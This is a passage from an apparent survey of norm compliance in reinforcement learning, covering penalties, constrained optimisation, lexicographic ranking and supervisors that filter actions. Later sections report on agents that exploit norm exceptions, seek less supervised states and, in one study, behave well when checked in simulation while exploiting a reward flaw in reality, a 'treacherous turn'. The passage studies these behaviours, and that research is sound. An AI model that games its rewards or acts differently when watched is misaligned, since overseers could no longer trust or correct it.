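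For the three remaining norm bases, training on images did not produce agents that played well, and the study omits their results. The difficulty is credit assignment, working out which earlier action led to a later reward or penalty. Pac-Man receives the penalty for breaking the hungry norm only when he reaches 100 points, possibly long after he has passed up a ghost, whereas he receives the penalty for breaking the vegan norm as soon as he eats one. Researchers who use reward machines address this problem with potential-based reward shaping, which rewards the agent for progress through the automaton before the final outcome. Neufeld and colleagues expect that this technique would need considerable adaptation to work with norms.

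### Comparison with planning methods

Two other methods had already dealt with the vegan and vegetarian norms in deep reinforcement learning. Policy fixes, which Adam and Eiter proposed in 2025, use answer set programming to plan the smallest change to an agent's decisions that restores compliance. OFTEN-DEEPRL, by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, brings such fixes into the agent's training. Both methods need an abstract model of the environment and handle only maintenance obligations. The figures for them below come from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' report, since the 2026 study did not rerun either method.

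| Method | Vegan: violations | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: violations | Vegetarian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bolt with PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| bolt with DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

For the vegan norm, the bolts did better on both measures. The vegetarian results are less clear, since PPO committed slightly fewer violations than OFTEN-DEEPRL but scored 176 points less, while DQN scored more but committed more violations. The bolts also benefited from more training steps, although each step of the planning methods takes considerably longer. The practical advantage of the bolts is that they require only a formula for each norm and labels for each state, not a model of how the ghosts move.

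### No action is ruled out

A penalty discourages violations but, unlike a shield, does not block them. A Pac-Man agent trained under the vegan norm, which forbids eating ghosts, can still eat one. It refrains only because training has given that action a low value, and it has to eat ghosts during training to learn that value. The number of violations that remain after training is measured empirically, for the vegan norm over 200,000 games per algorithm, all in one maze with the same two randomly moving ghosts.

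This approach also has proofs, but they concern the best possible policy. Neufeld and colleagues show that if the norms never conflict, an agent that is optimal for every norm's penalty minimises the expected number of violations of each norm, with later violations counting for less. The proof does not ensure that a neural network will learn such a policy, and DQN and PPO reached quite different violation rates with identical norms and penalties. In the tiny maze, a supervisor showed that most of the trained agent's violations had been avoidable. The 2026 study ran no supervisor alongside its agents, so it is unclear how many of their remaining violations were mistakes and how many happened because Pac-Man was trapped.

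## Constrained optimisation and the ranking of norms

A designer who uses a restraining bolt chooses a penalty, trains the agent and then counts the violations that remain. In constrained optimisation, the designer instead sets a limit on the average number of violations, and the training algorithm searches for a penalty that keeps the agent within it.

### A budget for violations

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It adds a cost function and a budget d to the ordinary decision problem. For a norm, the cost can be 1 at every step that breaks the norm and 0 at every other step. If the norm has a deadline, an automaton can detect these steps, as in a restraining bolt. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π, and C(π) its expected total cost. The problem is then to

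maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A designer with several norms can give each one its own cost and budget.

Suppose an agent can take a fast route, which earns 10 points and breaks a norm once, or a slow route, which earns 6 points and breaks no norm. A penalty deters the agent from the fast route only if it is larger than 4. If the designer doubles all the rewards, the routes earn 20 and 12 points, and the penalty has to be larger than 8. A penalty of 5, which worked before, no longer changes the agent's behaviour.

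Now suppose that the designer sets a budget of 0.25 expected violations per run. The agent may take the fast route in one run out of four, and its average reward is

0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7

Doubling the rewards raises this average to 14 but doesn't change how often the agent breaks the norm, because the budget limits the number of violations, whatever the rewards are. However, an agent that maximises reward will use the whole budget whenever violations increase its reward. Here it can do so only by choosing its route at random, because an agent that always takes the same route either exceeds the budget or earns only 6.

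### Finding the penalty during training

The usual way to solve such a problem is to combine the reward and the budget in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

The number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, works like a price per violation. The agent learns a policy that maximises L, while the training program adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d))

The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds its budget, falls while the agent stays below it, and never becomes negative. The step size η determines how fast the multiplier changes.

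In the two-route example, let λ start at 0 and let η be 1. For simplicity, assume that in each round the agent finds the best policy for the current multiplier, and that it takes the slow route if the two are equally good. In the first six rounds it takes the fast route, exceeding the budget by 0.75 each time. The multiplier then settles into a cycle:

| Round | Multiplier | Route | Violations minus budget |
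|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.75 | fast | +0.75 |
| 7 | 4.50 | slow | −0.25 |
| 8 | 4.25 | slow | −0.25 |
| 9 | 4.00 | slow | −0.25 |
| 10 | 3.75 | fast | +0.75 |

From round 6 on, the agent takes the fast route in one round out of four, so on average it meets the budget exactly. But each policy breaks the norm either on every run or never. If an engineer stopped training after round 10 and installed the latest policy, the agent would break the norm on every run. One remedy is to save the policies from a whole cycle and pick one at random for each run. The first six rounds show that a budget on the final behaviour does not limit violations during training.

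With a budget of 0, the multiplier can only rise. In this example it stops at 4, where the two routes are equally good, and the agent stays on the slow route. If every policy carries some risk of a violation, the multiplier rises forever and the reward gradually stops mattering.

### Violations in training and on average

Achiam and colleagues addressed violations during training in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). Their algorithm makes only small changes to the policy so that it can estimate their effect on reward and cost. At each update, it looks for the best such change that keeps the estimated cost within the budget. The paper proves a limit on how far one update can exceed the budget, but with neural networks the algorithm has to approximate the update that the proof describes.

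In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Safety Gym records costs separately from rewards, and they proposed measuring costs over all of training as well as at the end. In their tests, standard algorithms with a Lagrange multiplier stayed within the cost limit more reliably than constrained policy optimisation.

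A Lagrange multiplier can still leave many violations. In the LogiCity experiments by Ascari and colleagues, option shielding led to 87 per cent fewer violations than using no shield and 83 per cent fewer than a Lagrangian method. If both comparisons refer to the same runs, the Lagrangian method alone prevented only about a quarter of the violations that occurred with no shield.

Developers have also used Lagrangian methods to train language models. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues asked people to judge the helpfulness and the harmlessness of a model's answers separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements, then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on expected harm. Human evaluators rated the small language model Alpaca-7B as more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of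 this training.

The limit in *Safe RLHF* applies to the average over all prompts. Peng and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model can therefore offset harmful answers to some prompts with overly cautious answers to others, much as the agent in the example offsets one fast run with three slow ones. Their method, rectified policy optimisation, applies the limit to each prompt separately, and they report that it made Alpaca-7B and a small Llama model safer than earlier methods did.

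### A minimum probability of compliance

A designer can also state the limit as a probability. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use formulas such as "with probability at least 0.85, avoid the hazard until reaching the goal". In their logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever its best actions would bring about. The best actions are judged by a second, implicit reward that represents the norm, and the designer writes only the formula.

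Makarova and Abbas describe a care robot that earns more reward the sooner it has helped someone shower, made breakfast and reminded the person to take medication. The quickest order may conflict with the expectation that breakfast follows the shower and medication follows breakfast, except on fasting days. They argue that a single reward balancing these demands is hard to design, and that the norms are better expressed as a formula.

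A single formula of this kind differs little from a budget. In the two-route example, requiring the agent to avoid any violation with probability at least 0.75 permits the same policies as a budget of 0.25. But Makarova and Abbas consider only policies that always take the same action in a given state, so their agent would take the slow route every time and earn 6 points instead of 7. They acknowledge that a threshold may look arbitrary, but say engineers often derive it from the failure rates of a system's components and a wider safety case.

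Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula and improves it one state at a time:

1. For every state, calculate the probability x(s) of satisfying the formula under the current policy.
2. In the state under consideration, calculate for each action a the probability of satisfying the formula if the agent takes a now and then follows the current policy.
3. Keep the actions for which this probability is at least the threshold. If no behaviour from this state could satisfy the formula, keep all the actions.
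4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected return if this improves the policy.
5. Move on to the next state, and stop when a full pass changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas offer a proof that the algorithm ends with a policy that satisfies the formula and cannot be improved by a change in a single state without breaking the constraint. The proof assumes that step 3 keeps the whole policy above the threshold. This assumption does not always hold, because the threshold applies to the starting state but the algorithm uses it in every state.

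Suppose the robot must reach the hall with probability at least 0.5, and chance sends it left or right from the gate with equal probability. On the left, every door is locked. On the right, a safe path always leads to the hall, while a more profitable path leads there half the time. Taking the safe path gives an overall probability of 0.5, which just meets the requirement. The profitable path passes the test in step 3 because it leads to the hall with probability 0.5, but taking it lowers the overall probability to 0.25. Whether an action on the right is acceptable therefore depends on what happens on the left. This is also why no shield in the coin-toss example of Heck and colleagues could be both safe and maximally permissive.

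The tests used two small decision problems, with four and six states. In the first, the algorithm found the best policy for both formulas tested. In the second, where the agent had to reach a target with probability at least 0.3, it stopped at a policy that satisfied the formula but was worth only 26.03, while the best was worth 78.71. Letting the algorithm sometimes choose a permitted action at random helped it move on from such suboptimal policies, but for the formula about avoiding a hazard, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs at any level of randomness. Makarova and Abbas leave conflicts between norms to future work.

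### Putting norms in order

When two norms conflict, the constrained problem may have no solution because no policy meets both budgets. Lexicographic priority avoids this by ranking the norms and comparing policies on the top norm first. The policy with fewer expected violations of that norm always ranks higher. The second norm matters only if two policies tie on the first, and the task reward comes last. In the two-route example, the slow route would rank higher even if the fast one earned 10 million points.

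A large enough penalty can often produce the same choices. It has to exceed the reward gained from the forbidden behaviour divided by the number of violations this behaviour adds. On the fast route this is 4 ÷ 1 = 4. If the fast route broke the norm in only one run out of 100, the penalty would have to exceed 4 ÷ 0.01 = 400. (The proof in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* that the size of a penalty does not matter concerns only which policies comply best, before anyone weighs compliance against reward.)

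With several norms, the weights have to increase from one rank to the next. Let x₀ be the lowest-ranked objective and xₖ the highest. In their 2026 study, Neufeld and colleagues cite a result from Sherali and Soyster's *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983): there is a number b₀ such that, for every b of at least b₀, the lexicographically best solution maximises

x₀ + b x₁ + b² x₂ + … + bᵏ xₖ

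If there are only finitely many policies to choose from, some finite weight on violations is large enough that no gain in reward can offset an increase in expected violations. This is because any two policies that differ in their expected violations differ by at least some minimum amount, and the possible gain in reward has a maximum.

With infinitely many options, there may be no penalty weight that reproduces a strict ranking. Suppose that a car can choose any accident risk v between 0 and 1, and that driving less carefully gains it √v points. A strict ranking that puts safety first requires v = 0. With a penalty weight w, the car maximises √v − wv, and for any w above 0.5 the best choice is v = 1/(4w²), which shrinks as w grows but never reaches 0.

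### Calculating the weights

The method by which Neufeld and colleagues derived penalties for restraining bolts from a ranking in 2025 has three steps:

1. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration finds every policy that would be optimal for some set of weights. For each one, it records the expected violations of each norm and the expected task reward.
2. From this list, the designer's ranking picks out the lexicographically best policy.
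3. A linear program, which is a standard optimisation problem with linear constraints, finds the weights with the smallest sum for which this policy beats all the others by a small margin ε.

In the two-route example, the list contains the fast route, with 1 violation and 10 points, and the slow route, with 0 violations and 6 points. The slow route is lexicographically better. Its score after penalties is higher by the required margin if 6 ≥ 10 − r + ε, so the smallest suitable penalty r is 4 + ε. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy optimal under the calculated weights respects the ranking.

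They tested the method on the merchant game, ranking a norm to reach the market before sunset above a norm to avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market leads through a dangerous area. The method gave the more important market norm a weight of only 15.5, compared with 57.5 for the danger norm. Presumably the market norm needs less weight because selling goods at the market already earns the merchant a reward, while the danger norm has to outweigh the resources along the more dangerous route. The trained merchant crossed the first dangerous area to reach the market in time but went around the second, even though the way through it offered more resources. With only the danger norm, he circled near his home until the run ended.

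The calculated weights were 2.9 for the norm requiring the merchant to stay out of danger and 67.7 for the norm requiring him to hand over his goods if bandits attack. The penalties chosen by trial and error in 2024 were nearly twice as large, at 5 and 120.

In another test, the norms changed during a run. The merchant was forbidden to extract wood, except that from the fifteenth step on he could do so once. He passed the first tree, took wood from the second after the permission took effect, and took no more. When an operator suspends or restores a norm, the linear program may have to run again, but the list of policies remains valid.

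The drawback is that compiling this list can take a lot of computation. In the worst case, the number of policies on it is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, and each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states. For the market and danger norms, the calculation took about two and a half hours on one processor core. Neufeld and colleagues report only that it used less than 256 gigabytes of memory. The calculation also requires the environment's transition probabilities, while a restraining bolt with penalties chosen by hand works without a model.

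### The car that stays in the garage

The 2026 study raises a more basic objection to strict rankings. If a self-driving car's most important norm is to avoid collisions, and there is no risk of a collision in the garage, the car will never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk and under a strict ranking no benefit can outweigh it. The car will also break lower-ranked norms that require it to drive. For example, if a duty to take injured people to hospital ranks below avoiding collisions, the car will leave them where they are.

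Suppose a trip is worth 10 points and has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. A collision penalty above 10 million points keeps the car in the garage, and any smaller penalty lets it drive. A budget of one expected collision per million trips would also let it drive. A strict ranking that puts avoiding collisions first keeps the car in the garage and gives the designer no way to set an acceptable level of risk.

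The Pac-Man agent in the previous section that put compliance strictly first behaved this way, never leaving its starting position. Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explains that any other action carried some risk of a violation.

Schiehl's own agents used a ranking with a tolerance, a method Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2022. At each step, the agent keeps every action whose expected violations are within a tolerance τ of the lowest, then chooses among these by expected reward. Schiehl tested the method in the tiny maze with one ghost, where a Pac-Man that eats no ghosts can score at most 599. Each row of the table averages five agents, which trained for 19,000 games and then played 1,000 more. Some agents stored Q-values in a lookup table, and others used a neural network.

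| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| table, reward only | 81.8% | 526 | 586 |
| network, reward only | 94.5% | 735 | 993 |
| table, ranked | 95.5% | 556 | 37 |
| network, ranked | 95.0% | 545 | 1.2 |

The ranked agents left their starting position, won most of their games and rarely ate a ghost, but they still had to learn this by breaking the norm. The best ranked network agent's violations rose until about 2,000 training games and then fell. After about 5,000 games, it committed fewer violations than the best agent with a table.

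In the larger maze with 97 pellets, the method failed. The ranked network agent ate 1,188 ghosts in 1,000 games, more than the 1,080 eaten by an agent trained on reward alone, and its violations increased during training. It won 3 per cent of its games, while the reward-only agent won 17 per cent. Schiehl suspects that the neural network's design and settings were responsible, but he lacked the computing power to explore them. The tolerance may also have contributed. It grew from 0.1 to 1 during training, and eating a ghost also counts as 1, so by the end an action that led to one extra violation could pass the filter. However, agents with the same tolerance complied almost perfectly in the tiny maze.

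In a third maze, Pac-Man stood between two ghosts with no pellets to collect. The norms forbade him to eat ghosts but required him to eat the orange one if he ate any. In every test game, a tabular ranked agent stayed still until a ghost killed it, and so broke no norm. When Schiehl allowed it to move only east or west, either of which meant eating a ghost, it always chose the orange one. The agent thus ate the orange ghost only when it could not avoid eating a ghost, and did not treat the second norm as permission to eat orange ghosts.

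### Loosening the ranking

For deep reinforcement learning, Neufeld and colleagues gave up strict ranking in 2026 and kept only a weak version of it. The score by which they chose between sets of penalties is a weighted sum:

ζ = (average return ÷ highest possible return) + Σ bʳ⁽ⁱ⁾ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of possible violations of norm i that the agent avoids, and r(i) is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. Two norms may share a rank. With a very large b, the score reproduces a strict ranking. With b = 1, all the norms and the task count equally. The researchers used b = 10.

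For the hungry vegetarian Pac-Man, "hungry" has rank 2 and "vegetarian" has rank 1, so their weights are 100 and 10, and the game score has a weight of 1. A set of penalties that reduces compliance with "hungry" by one percentage point can therefore win if it improves compliance with "vegetarian" by more than ten.

The search uses this score only to choose between sets of penalties after training, not to reward the agent. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core. When a norm base needs that many steps, the search's 500 agents take about 2,500 hours of processor time to train.

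In the search, raising the penalty under the vegan norm reduced both violations and the game score until both levelled off. When the norm base also contained the hungry norm, too high a penalty for eating ghosts could increase violations of "hungry", even though "hungry" had priority. Changing the penalty for one norm can therefore reduce compliance with another, so a designer has to tune the penalties together.

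To find out how much the choice of b matters, Neufeld and colleagues recalculated which set of penalties they had tried for the hungry vegetarian would have been best for other values of b. As b increased, moving closer to a strict ranking, compliance with the higher-ranked norm, "hungry", improved only marginally, while violations of the lower-ranked norm, "vegetarian", rose considerably. The game score also rose, because Pac-Man was eating more ghosts.

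The analysis covers only one norm base. The search targeted penalties that do well at b = 10, so it may have missed sets that would do better at much higher values of b. The value of b settles conflicts between norms, but it also affects how much compliance counts against the game score, because the score is part of the same sum. At b = 10, an extra tenth of the highest possible return offsets a loss of one percentage point of compliance with "vegetarian", or a tenth of a percentage point with "hungry".

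## What agents learn to do when reward favours breaking a norm

A penalty deters an agent only if it costs more than the violation earns, and finding one that does can take thousands of hours of processor time. Blocking forbidden actions seems to avoid the problem, because an agent cannot profit from an action it never carries out. On this view, a shield or a normative supervisor removes the incentive to break a norm along with the opportunity. The argument has three premises:

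1. The filter stops every violation, so the agent never earns reward from one.
2. The filter lets through only behaviour that the author of the norm would accept.
3. The agent takes the filter into account as it learns, so it stops preferring the blocked actions.

When reward favours breaking a norm, an agent whose actions are filtered for compliance may learn to enter situations where no compliant action is available, or to bring about an exception to the norm. Some learning methods also don't account for the filter, so the agent complies only while the filter is running.

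### Situations with no compliant action

The normative supervisor checks only one step ahead, and when every available action breaks a norm, it allows the least bad one. Suppose the garden has the longer path, which returns 3.85, and a small yard next to the gate. The yard's only exit leads onto the lawn, and the robot can neither stop nor turn round inside. At the gate, the supervisor blocks the lawn but allows the yard, because entering the yard breaks no norm. Once inside, the robot can only move onto the lawn, so the supervisor records a violation and lets it cross. This route takes three steps and returns −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 9 = 5.39, which is more than the longer path returns, so a robot that trains with this supervisor will learn to go through the yard.

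A classical shield for the same norm would keep the robot from entering the yard, because once inside, the robot can no longer keep off the lawn. So whether a filter stops every violation depends on how far ahead it checks.

An agent can also get trapped without gaining anything. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car that planned its route without considering the local rules. The car follows a one-way street to a private road, where it must either trespass or reverse illegally. An experiment can show that reward draws agents into traps only if it finds more violations than such accidents would produce.

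Neufeld and colleagues thought they had found such an effect in their 2022 Pac-Man tests. The "all-or-nothing" norm base forbids Pac-Man to eat ghosts, but once he has eaten one, the supervisor records this and a defeater cancels the ban for the rest of the game. After one violation, he can therefore eat up to three more ghosts, worth 600 points, without breaking the norm again. A milder version, "switch", lifts the ban only for ghosts of the colour he has already eaten. Each row covers 1,000 games.

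| Norm base | Games won | Average score | Violations | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vegan | 90.7% | 1210 | about 43 | about 43 |
| all-or-nothing | 91.4% | 1232 | 55 | 97 |
| switch | 90.6% | 1216 | 57 | 68 |

Neufeld and colleagues call the violation rate under the new norm bases significantly higher and attribute the increase to learning. They argue that under the plain vegan norm, reward from eating ghosts was too rare to influence the agent much. When a first violation made further ghosts available, the extra reward had more influence, and Pac-Man ended up more and more often in places where he could not avoid eating a ghost.

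The 42 additional ghosts in the all-or-nothing games do not support this explanation, because by then the norms permitted Pac-Man to eat them. The relevant comparison is between 55 violations and about 43. If violations are rare and independent, the standard deviation of the difference between the two counts is roughly √(55 + 43) ≈ 9.9. The gap of 12 is therefore 1.2 standard deviations, and two batches of games with the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much about one time in four. The 57 violations under "switch" are 1.4 standard deviations above 43, a difference that could also be due to chance.

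The comparison is slightly biased against the explanation, because an all-or-nothing game can contain only one violation, while some of the 43 ghosts in the vegan games may have come from the same game. Counting games instead of ghosts would widen the gap, but the gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if the 43 ghosts came from 36 games or fewer.

The explanation also requires the agent to have learned while the norms were in force. The results list the same "hungry" policy for all three norm bases, and Neufeld and colleagues call that policy ethically agnostic. In a 2024 paper, Neufeld describes the supervisor as correcting an agent that has already finished training, and names as a drawback that such an agent cannot learn to avoid situations where compliance is impossible. If so, it could not learn to seek them either. Until Pac-Man eats his first ghost,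 the vegan and all-or-nothing norm bases forbid the same moves, so an agent that has stopped learning must commit its first violation equally often under both, apart from chance. If the agent kept learning under the norms, the explanation could be right, but the counts are too close to show it.

There is better evidence that training can change how often an agent gets trapped, though it concerns agents that learn to avoid traps. Neufeld reports that inevitable violations became less frequent when an agent had trained with penalties for violations before the supervisor filtered its actions. In the larger Pac-Man maze, the agent ate 21 ghosts with both the penalties and the filter, and 43 with the filter alone. That gap is 2.75 standard deviations, which chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. If penalties can teach an agent to avoid traps, rewards could presumably teach it to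 walk into them, as in the yard, but the all-or-nothing games do not demonstrate this.

### Withholding the reward

As a remedy, Neufeld and colleagues suggest withholding rewards for outcomes that result from a violation. This is easy in Pac-Man, where the trainer can leave out the 200 points for eating a forbidden ghost and, under the all-or-nothing norm base, the points for every ghost that the first violation made available.

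In the garden, the robot gains by crossing the lawn because it delivers the parcel sooner, and the delivery itself is legitimate. To remove that gain, the trainer would have to withhold the 10 points for the delivery. Crossing the lawn would then return −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, and the robot would take the path instead. In a longer task with many deliveries, however, someone would have to work out which later rewards resulted from the violation and which the robot would have earned anyway.

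Withholding reward for a violation also gives the agent no reason to avoid it. A Pac-Man agent that earns nothing for eating ghosts will still enter a corridor with a scared ghost at each end to collect the pellets inside. To keep it out, the trainer has to penalise violations, which again raises the question of how large the penalty should be.

### Exceptions the agent brings about

A filter that stops every violation can still let through behaviour that the norm was meant to prevent. In norm avoidance, an agent deliberately triggers an exception to a norm so that it can do what the norm would otherwise forbid. Alcaraz illustrates this with the COVID-19 lockdowns, when dog adoptions rose around the world, partly because people who had a dog to walk could leave the house. Logicians had discussed the problem since the 1990s, and Alcaraz encountered it while testing the argument-based judge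 described earlier.

A shield would not help, however many steps it looked ahead, because the exception is part of the rule it enforces. Suppose the robot may cross the lawn whenever something blocks the path. It could then block the path with its own parcel and cross the lawn without a violation. The original wording, which mentions builders, is safer because the robot cannot summon them. A similar problem arises in Pac-Man if the norms forbid eating ghosts but allow Pac-Man to eat an adjacent orange ghost in self-defence. Since eating ghosts earns points, Pac-Man has an incentive to move next to orange ones.

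Alcaraz's main example is a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. If it leaves a stop on time, it can reach the next one on time without speeding. If it waits, it picks up more passengers, earns more reward, and is then allowed to speed because it is late.

The formal definition uses three terms. A norm is defeated while an exception suspends it. An act is non-compliant if it is contrary to what the norm requires, whether or not the norm is defeated. It is a violation only if the norm is not defeated. The speeding tram is therefore non-compliant but commits no violation. Such an act counts as norm avoidance unless the agent has one of two excuses:

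- Something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and the agent had no compliant route to its goal.
- The agent defeated the norm while following a fully compliant route to one of its goals, and every compliant route to that goal would have defeated it.

The version above fits Alcaraz's examples, but the wording in his thesis is different and, read literally, requires both excuses at once. Under that reading, a car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle has completely blocked the road would be in the wrong, though he treats this as correct behaviour.

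Alcaraz distinguishes norm avoidance from reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing the task the designer intended. The tram does carry its passengers, but not in the way the designer expected.

He also argues that designers should hold machines to a stricter standard than people. A law against adopting dogs during a lockdown would punish people who simply wanted a dog, and people have a right to adopt one whatever their motives. Artificial agents have no such rights, so in his view they should behave ideally, not just permissibly. But a designer who accepts this still needs a way to tell whether an agent is using an exception properly or exploiting it.

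### A test of responsibility

Alcaraz's answer is to ask whether the agent could have made the exception less likely. During training, the agent receives a signal D of −1 at every step in which the norm is defeated, and 0 otherwise. From this signal it learns a separate estimate, Q_D, for each action. After each step, the estimate moves towards

min( D, max Q_D(s′, a′) )

This passes back the worst value on the route instead of the sum. With a sum, a longer route would look worse merely because the norm stayed defeated for more steps.

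The agent is responsible for defeating the norm if it takes action a in state s although some other available action x had a higher value:

Q_D(s, x) > Q_D(s, a)

When the tram is at its stop, leaving on time has a value of 0 and waiting has a value of −1, so a tram that waits is responsible for its delay. If an accident further down the line will make the tram late either way, both actions have a value of −1 and the tram is not responsible. The agent stores the verdict for the rest of the run so that it can apply it when it later has the opportunity to speed.

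Alcaraz proposes three ways to use the test. Each ranks the agent's objectives strictly:

- The basic version, Lex, first minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated, and only then maximises reward.
- Lex-C adds two objectives just above reward: reaching as many goals as possible and, after that, minimising non-compliance of every kind. It should therefore prefer a compliant detour even when someone else has defeated the norm.
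- Lex-O has the same order but grants an excuse. If the agent defeated the norm while taking the best violation-free route to some goal, and that route did not itself rely on the exception, later non-compliance does not count against it.

He compared them with a policy that only maximises reward, in six small decision problems he built by hand. In the energy cases, a system draws power from a shared pool. It may buy from the national grid only if it has drawn less than its optimal amount from the pool, so it can obtain permission to buy by deliberately drawing too little.

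| Case | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car, blocked road, no detour | drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| car, blocked road, longer detour | take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| energy, one goal | draw the optimal amount and do not buy | no | yes | yes | yes |
| energy, with sharing as a second goal | leave some for the neighbours, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
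| tram, one goal | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| tram, with a busy stop as a second goal | wait, then keep to the limit and shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Total correct | | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The reward-only policy is a weak baseline. It creates an exception for itself only in the tram case with one goal. In both energy cases and at the busy stop, it breaks the norm outright, which an ordinary penalty might have prevented. A stronger baseline would have been an agent that first minimises violations and then maximises reward, with no test of responsibility. In the energy case with one goal, such an agent could draw too little from the pool and buy the rest without any violation.

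Whether a method gets five or six cases right depends on a moral judgement. Alcaraz thinks that when the system leaves energy for its neighbours, it may also use the permission to buy. He recommends Lex-C to anyone who disagrees. On that view, Lex-C would be right in all six cases and Lex-O in five.

### From six cases to real environments

Each problem has a few states and one norm, and every action has only one outcome. Alcaraz chose the cases to cover every combination of who defeated the norm, whether a compliant route exists, and whether the agent has a second goal. The rankings produce the intended answers in these combinations, but the results do not show how often an agent in a larger environment would find some other way round a norm.

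The test of responsibility is much harsher when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a tram can choose between two lines, one with a 2 per cent higher risk of delay. If it takes that line because more people live there, it becomes responsible for any delay that follows, since the other line had a higher Q_D. Learned estimates also contain small errors, so even when two actions are equally likely to defeat the norm, one will usually appear slightly better. Alcaraz suggests allowing a margin of tolerance when the agent filters actions. The margin would have to be wide enough to absorb these errors but narrow enough to catch a tram that is needlessly slow.

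Lex-C and Lex-O also require a list of goal states, and the verdict can depend on that list. At the ordinary stop, the additional passengers only add reward, so waiting for them is an abuse, whereas at the busy stop serving them is a goal, so the tram may wait. A transport company that listed "carry more passengers" as a goal at every stop would remove much of the protection against such abuse.

Finally, the test applies to one agent at a time. Two trams could delay each other, and each could then speed because of the delay the other caused. Alcaraz notes that his approach does not cover this kind of collaboration and leaves it to future work.

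### Which learning rules ignore an override

A supervisor that overrides an agent's actions also affects what the agent learns, in ways that depend on the learning method. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this by extending the Markov decision process with a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary decision process, this is the probability that the policy chooses a. With a shield, it is 0 for every blocked action. Because P_A depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who tests the agent in one situation before deciding what to allow in another.

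The agent need not observe the override in order to adapt to it. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model to make this explicit: the agent's decision can depend on the state but not on the result of the modification. Any adaptation comes from the way training turns experience into a policy. Langlois and Everitt compare four methods. Three of them correct a Q-value after each step, and differ in how they value the next state s′:

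| Method | Target for the Q-value | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ × value of the best action in s′ | ignores them |
| virtual Sarsa | r + γ × value of the action the policy chooses in s′ | ignores them |
| empirical Sarsa | r + γ × value of the action that takes place in s′ | allows for future overrides, but not for one at the current step |

The fourth method, evolution strategies, tries many slightly different policies and moves towards those with the highest total reward, without using Q-values. It therefore adapts to overrides in whatever ways increase that reward.

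Suppose the robot has learned that in the garden the lawn is worth 7.1 and the path 5.39, and that a supervisor now always replaces "lawn" with "path". The robot is in the street, one step from the gate. Q-learning values the walk to the gate at −1 + 0.9 × 7.1 = 5.39, as if the robot could still cross the lawn. Empirical Sarsa values it at −1 + 0.9 × 5.39 ≈ 3.85. If there is another entrance worth 4.5, where the robot can cross a lawn without supervision, the Q-learning robot will go to the supervised gate and the empirical Sarsa robot to the other entrance.

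Langlois and Everitt call this preference for less supervised places an adversarial state incentive. They distinguish it from an adversarial policy incentive, which leads an agent to change its policy so that the supervisor has no reason to step in. Empirical Sarsa can produce only the state incentive, evolution strategies can produce both, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa produce neither. Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it learns from the policy it is currently following, which counts against other researchers' suspicion that learning this way makes a method respond to overrides.

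### An agent that behaves in simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods on a problem in which the agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. To ensure exploration, it ends up in the one it didn't choose 10 per cent of the time. In simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 points and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

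All 100 training runs of each method ended with the same policy. The average rewards below are undiscounted and follow from the rules of the problem. The last column gives the reward each policy would earn if the supervisor were removed after training.

| Method | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Reward with supervisor | Reward without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | exploits | −2.6 | 2.8 |
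| empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | exploits | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| evolution strategies | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| (honest policy, for comparison) | reality | completes | completes | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents keep trying to exploit the flaw in reality, and the supervisor keeps stopping them. The empirical Sarsa agent retreats to the simulation, where nobody intervenes. Evolution strategies find the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent cooperates until it can safely stop. They argue that the agents that earn the least may be preferable, because their repeated attempts show the supervisor that the reward has a flaw.

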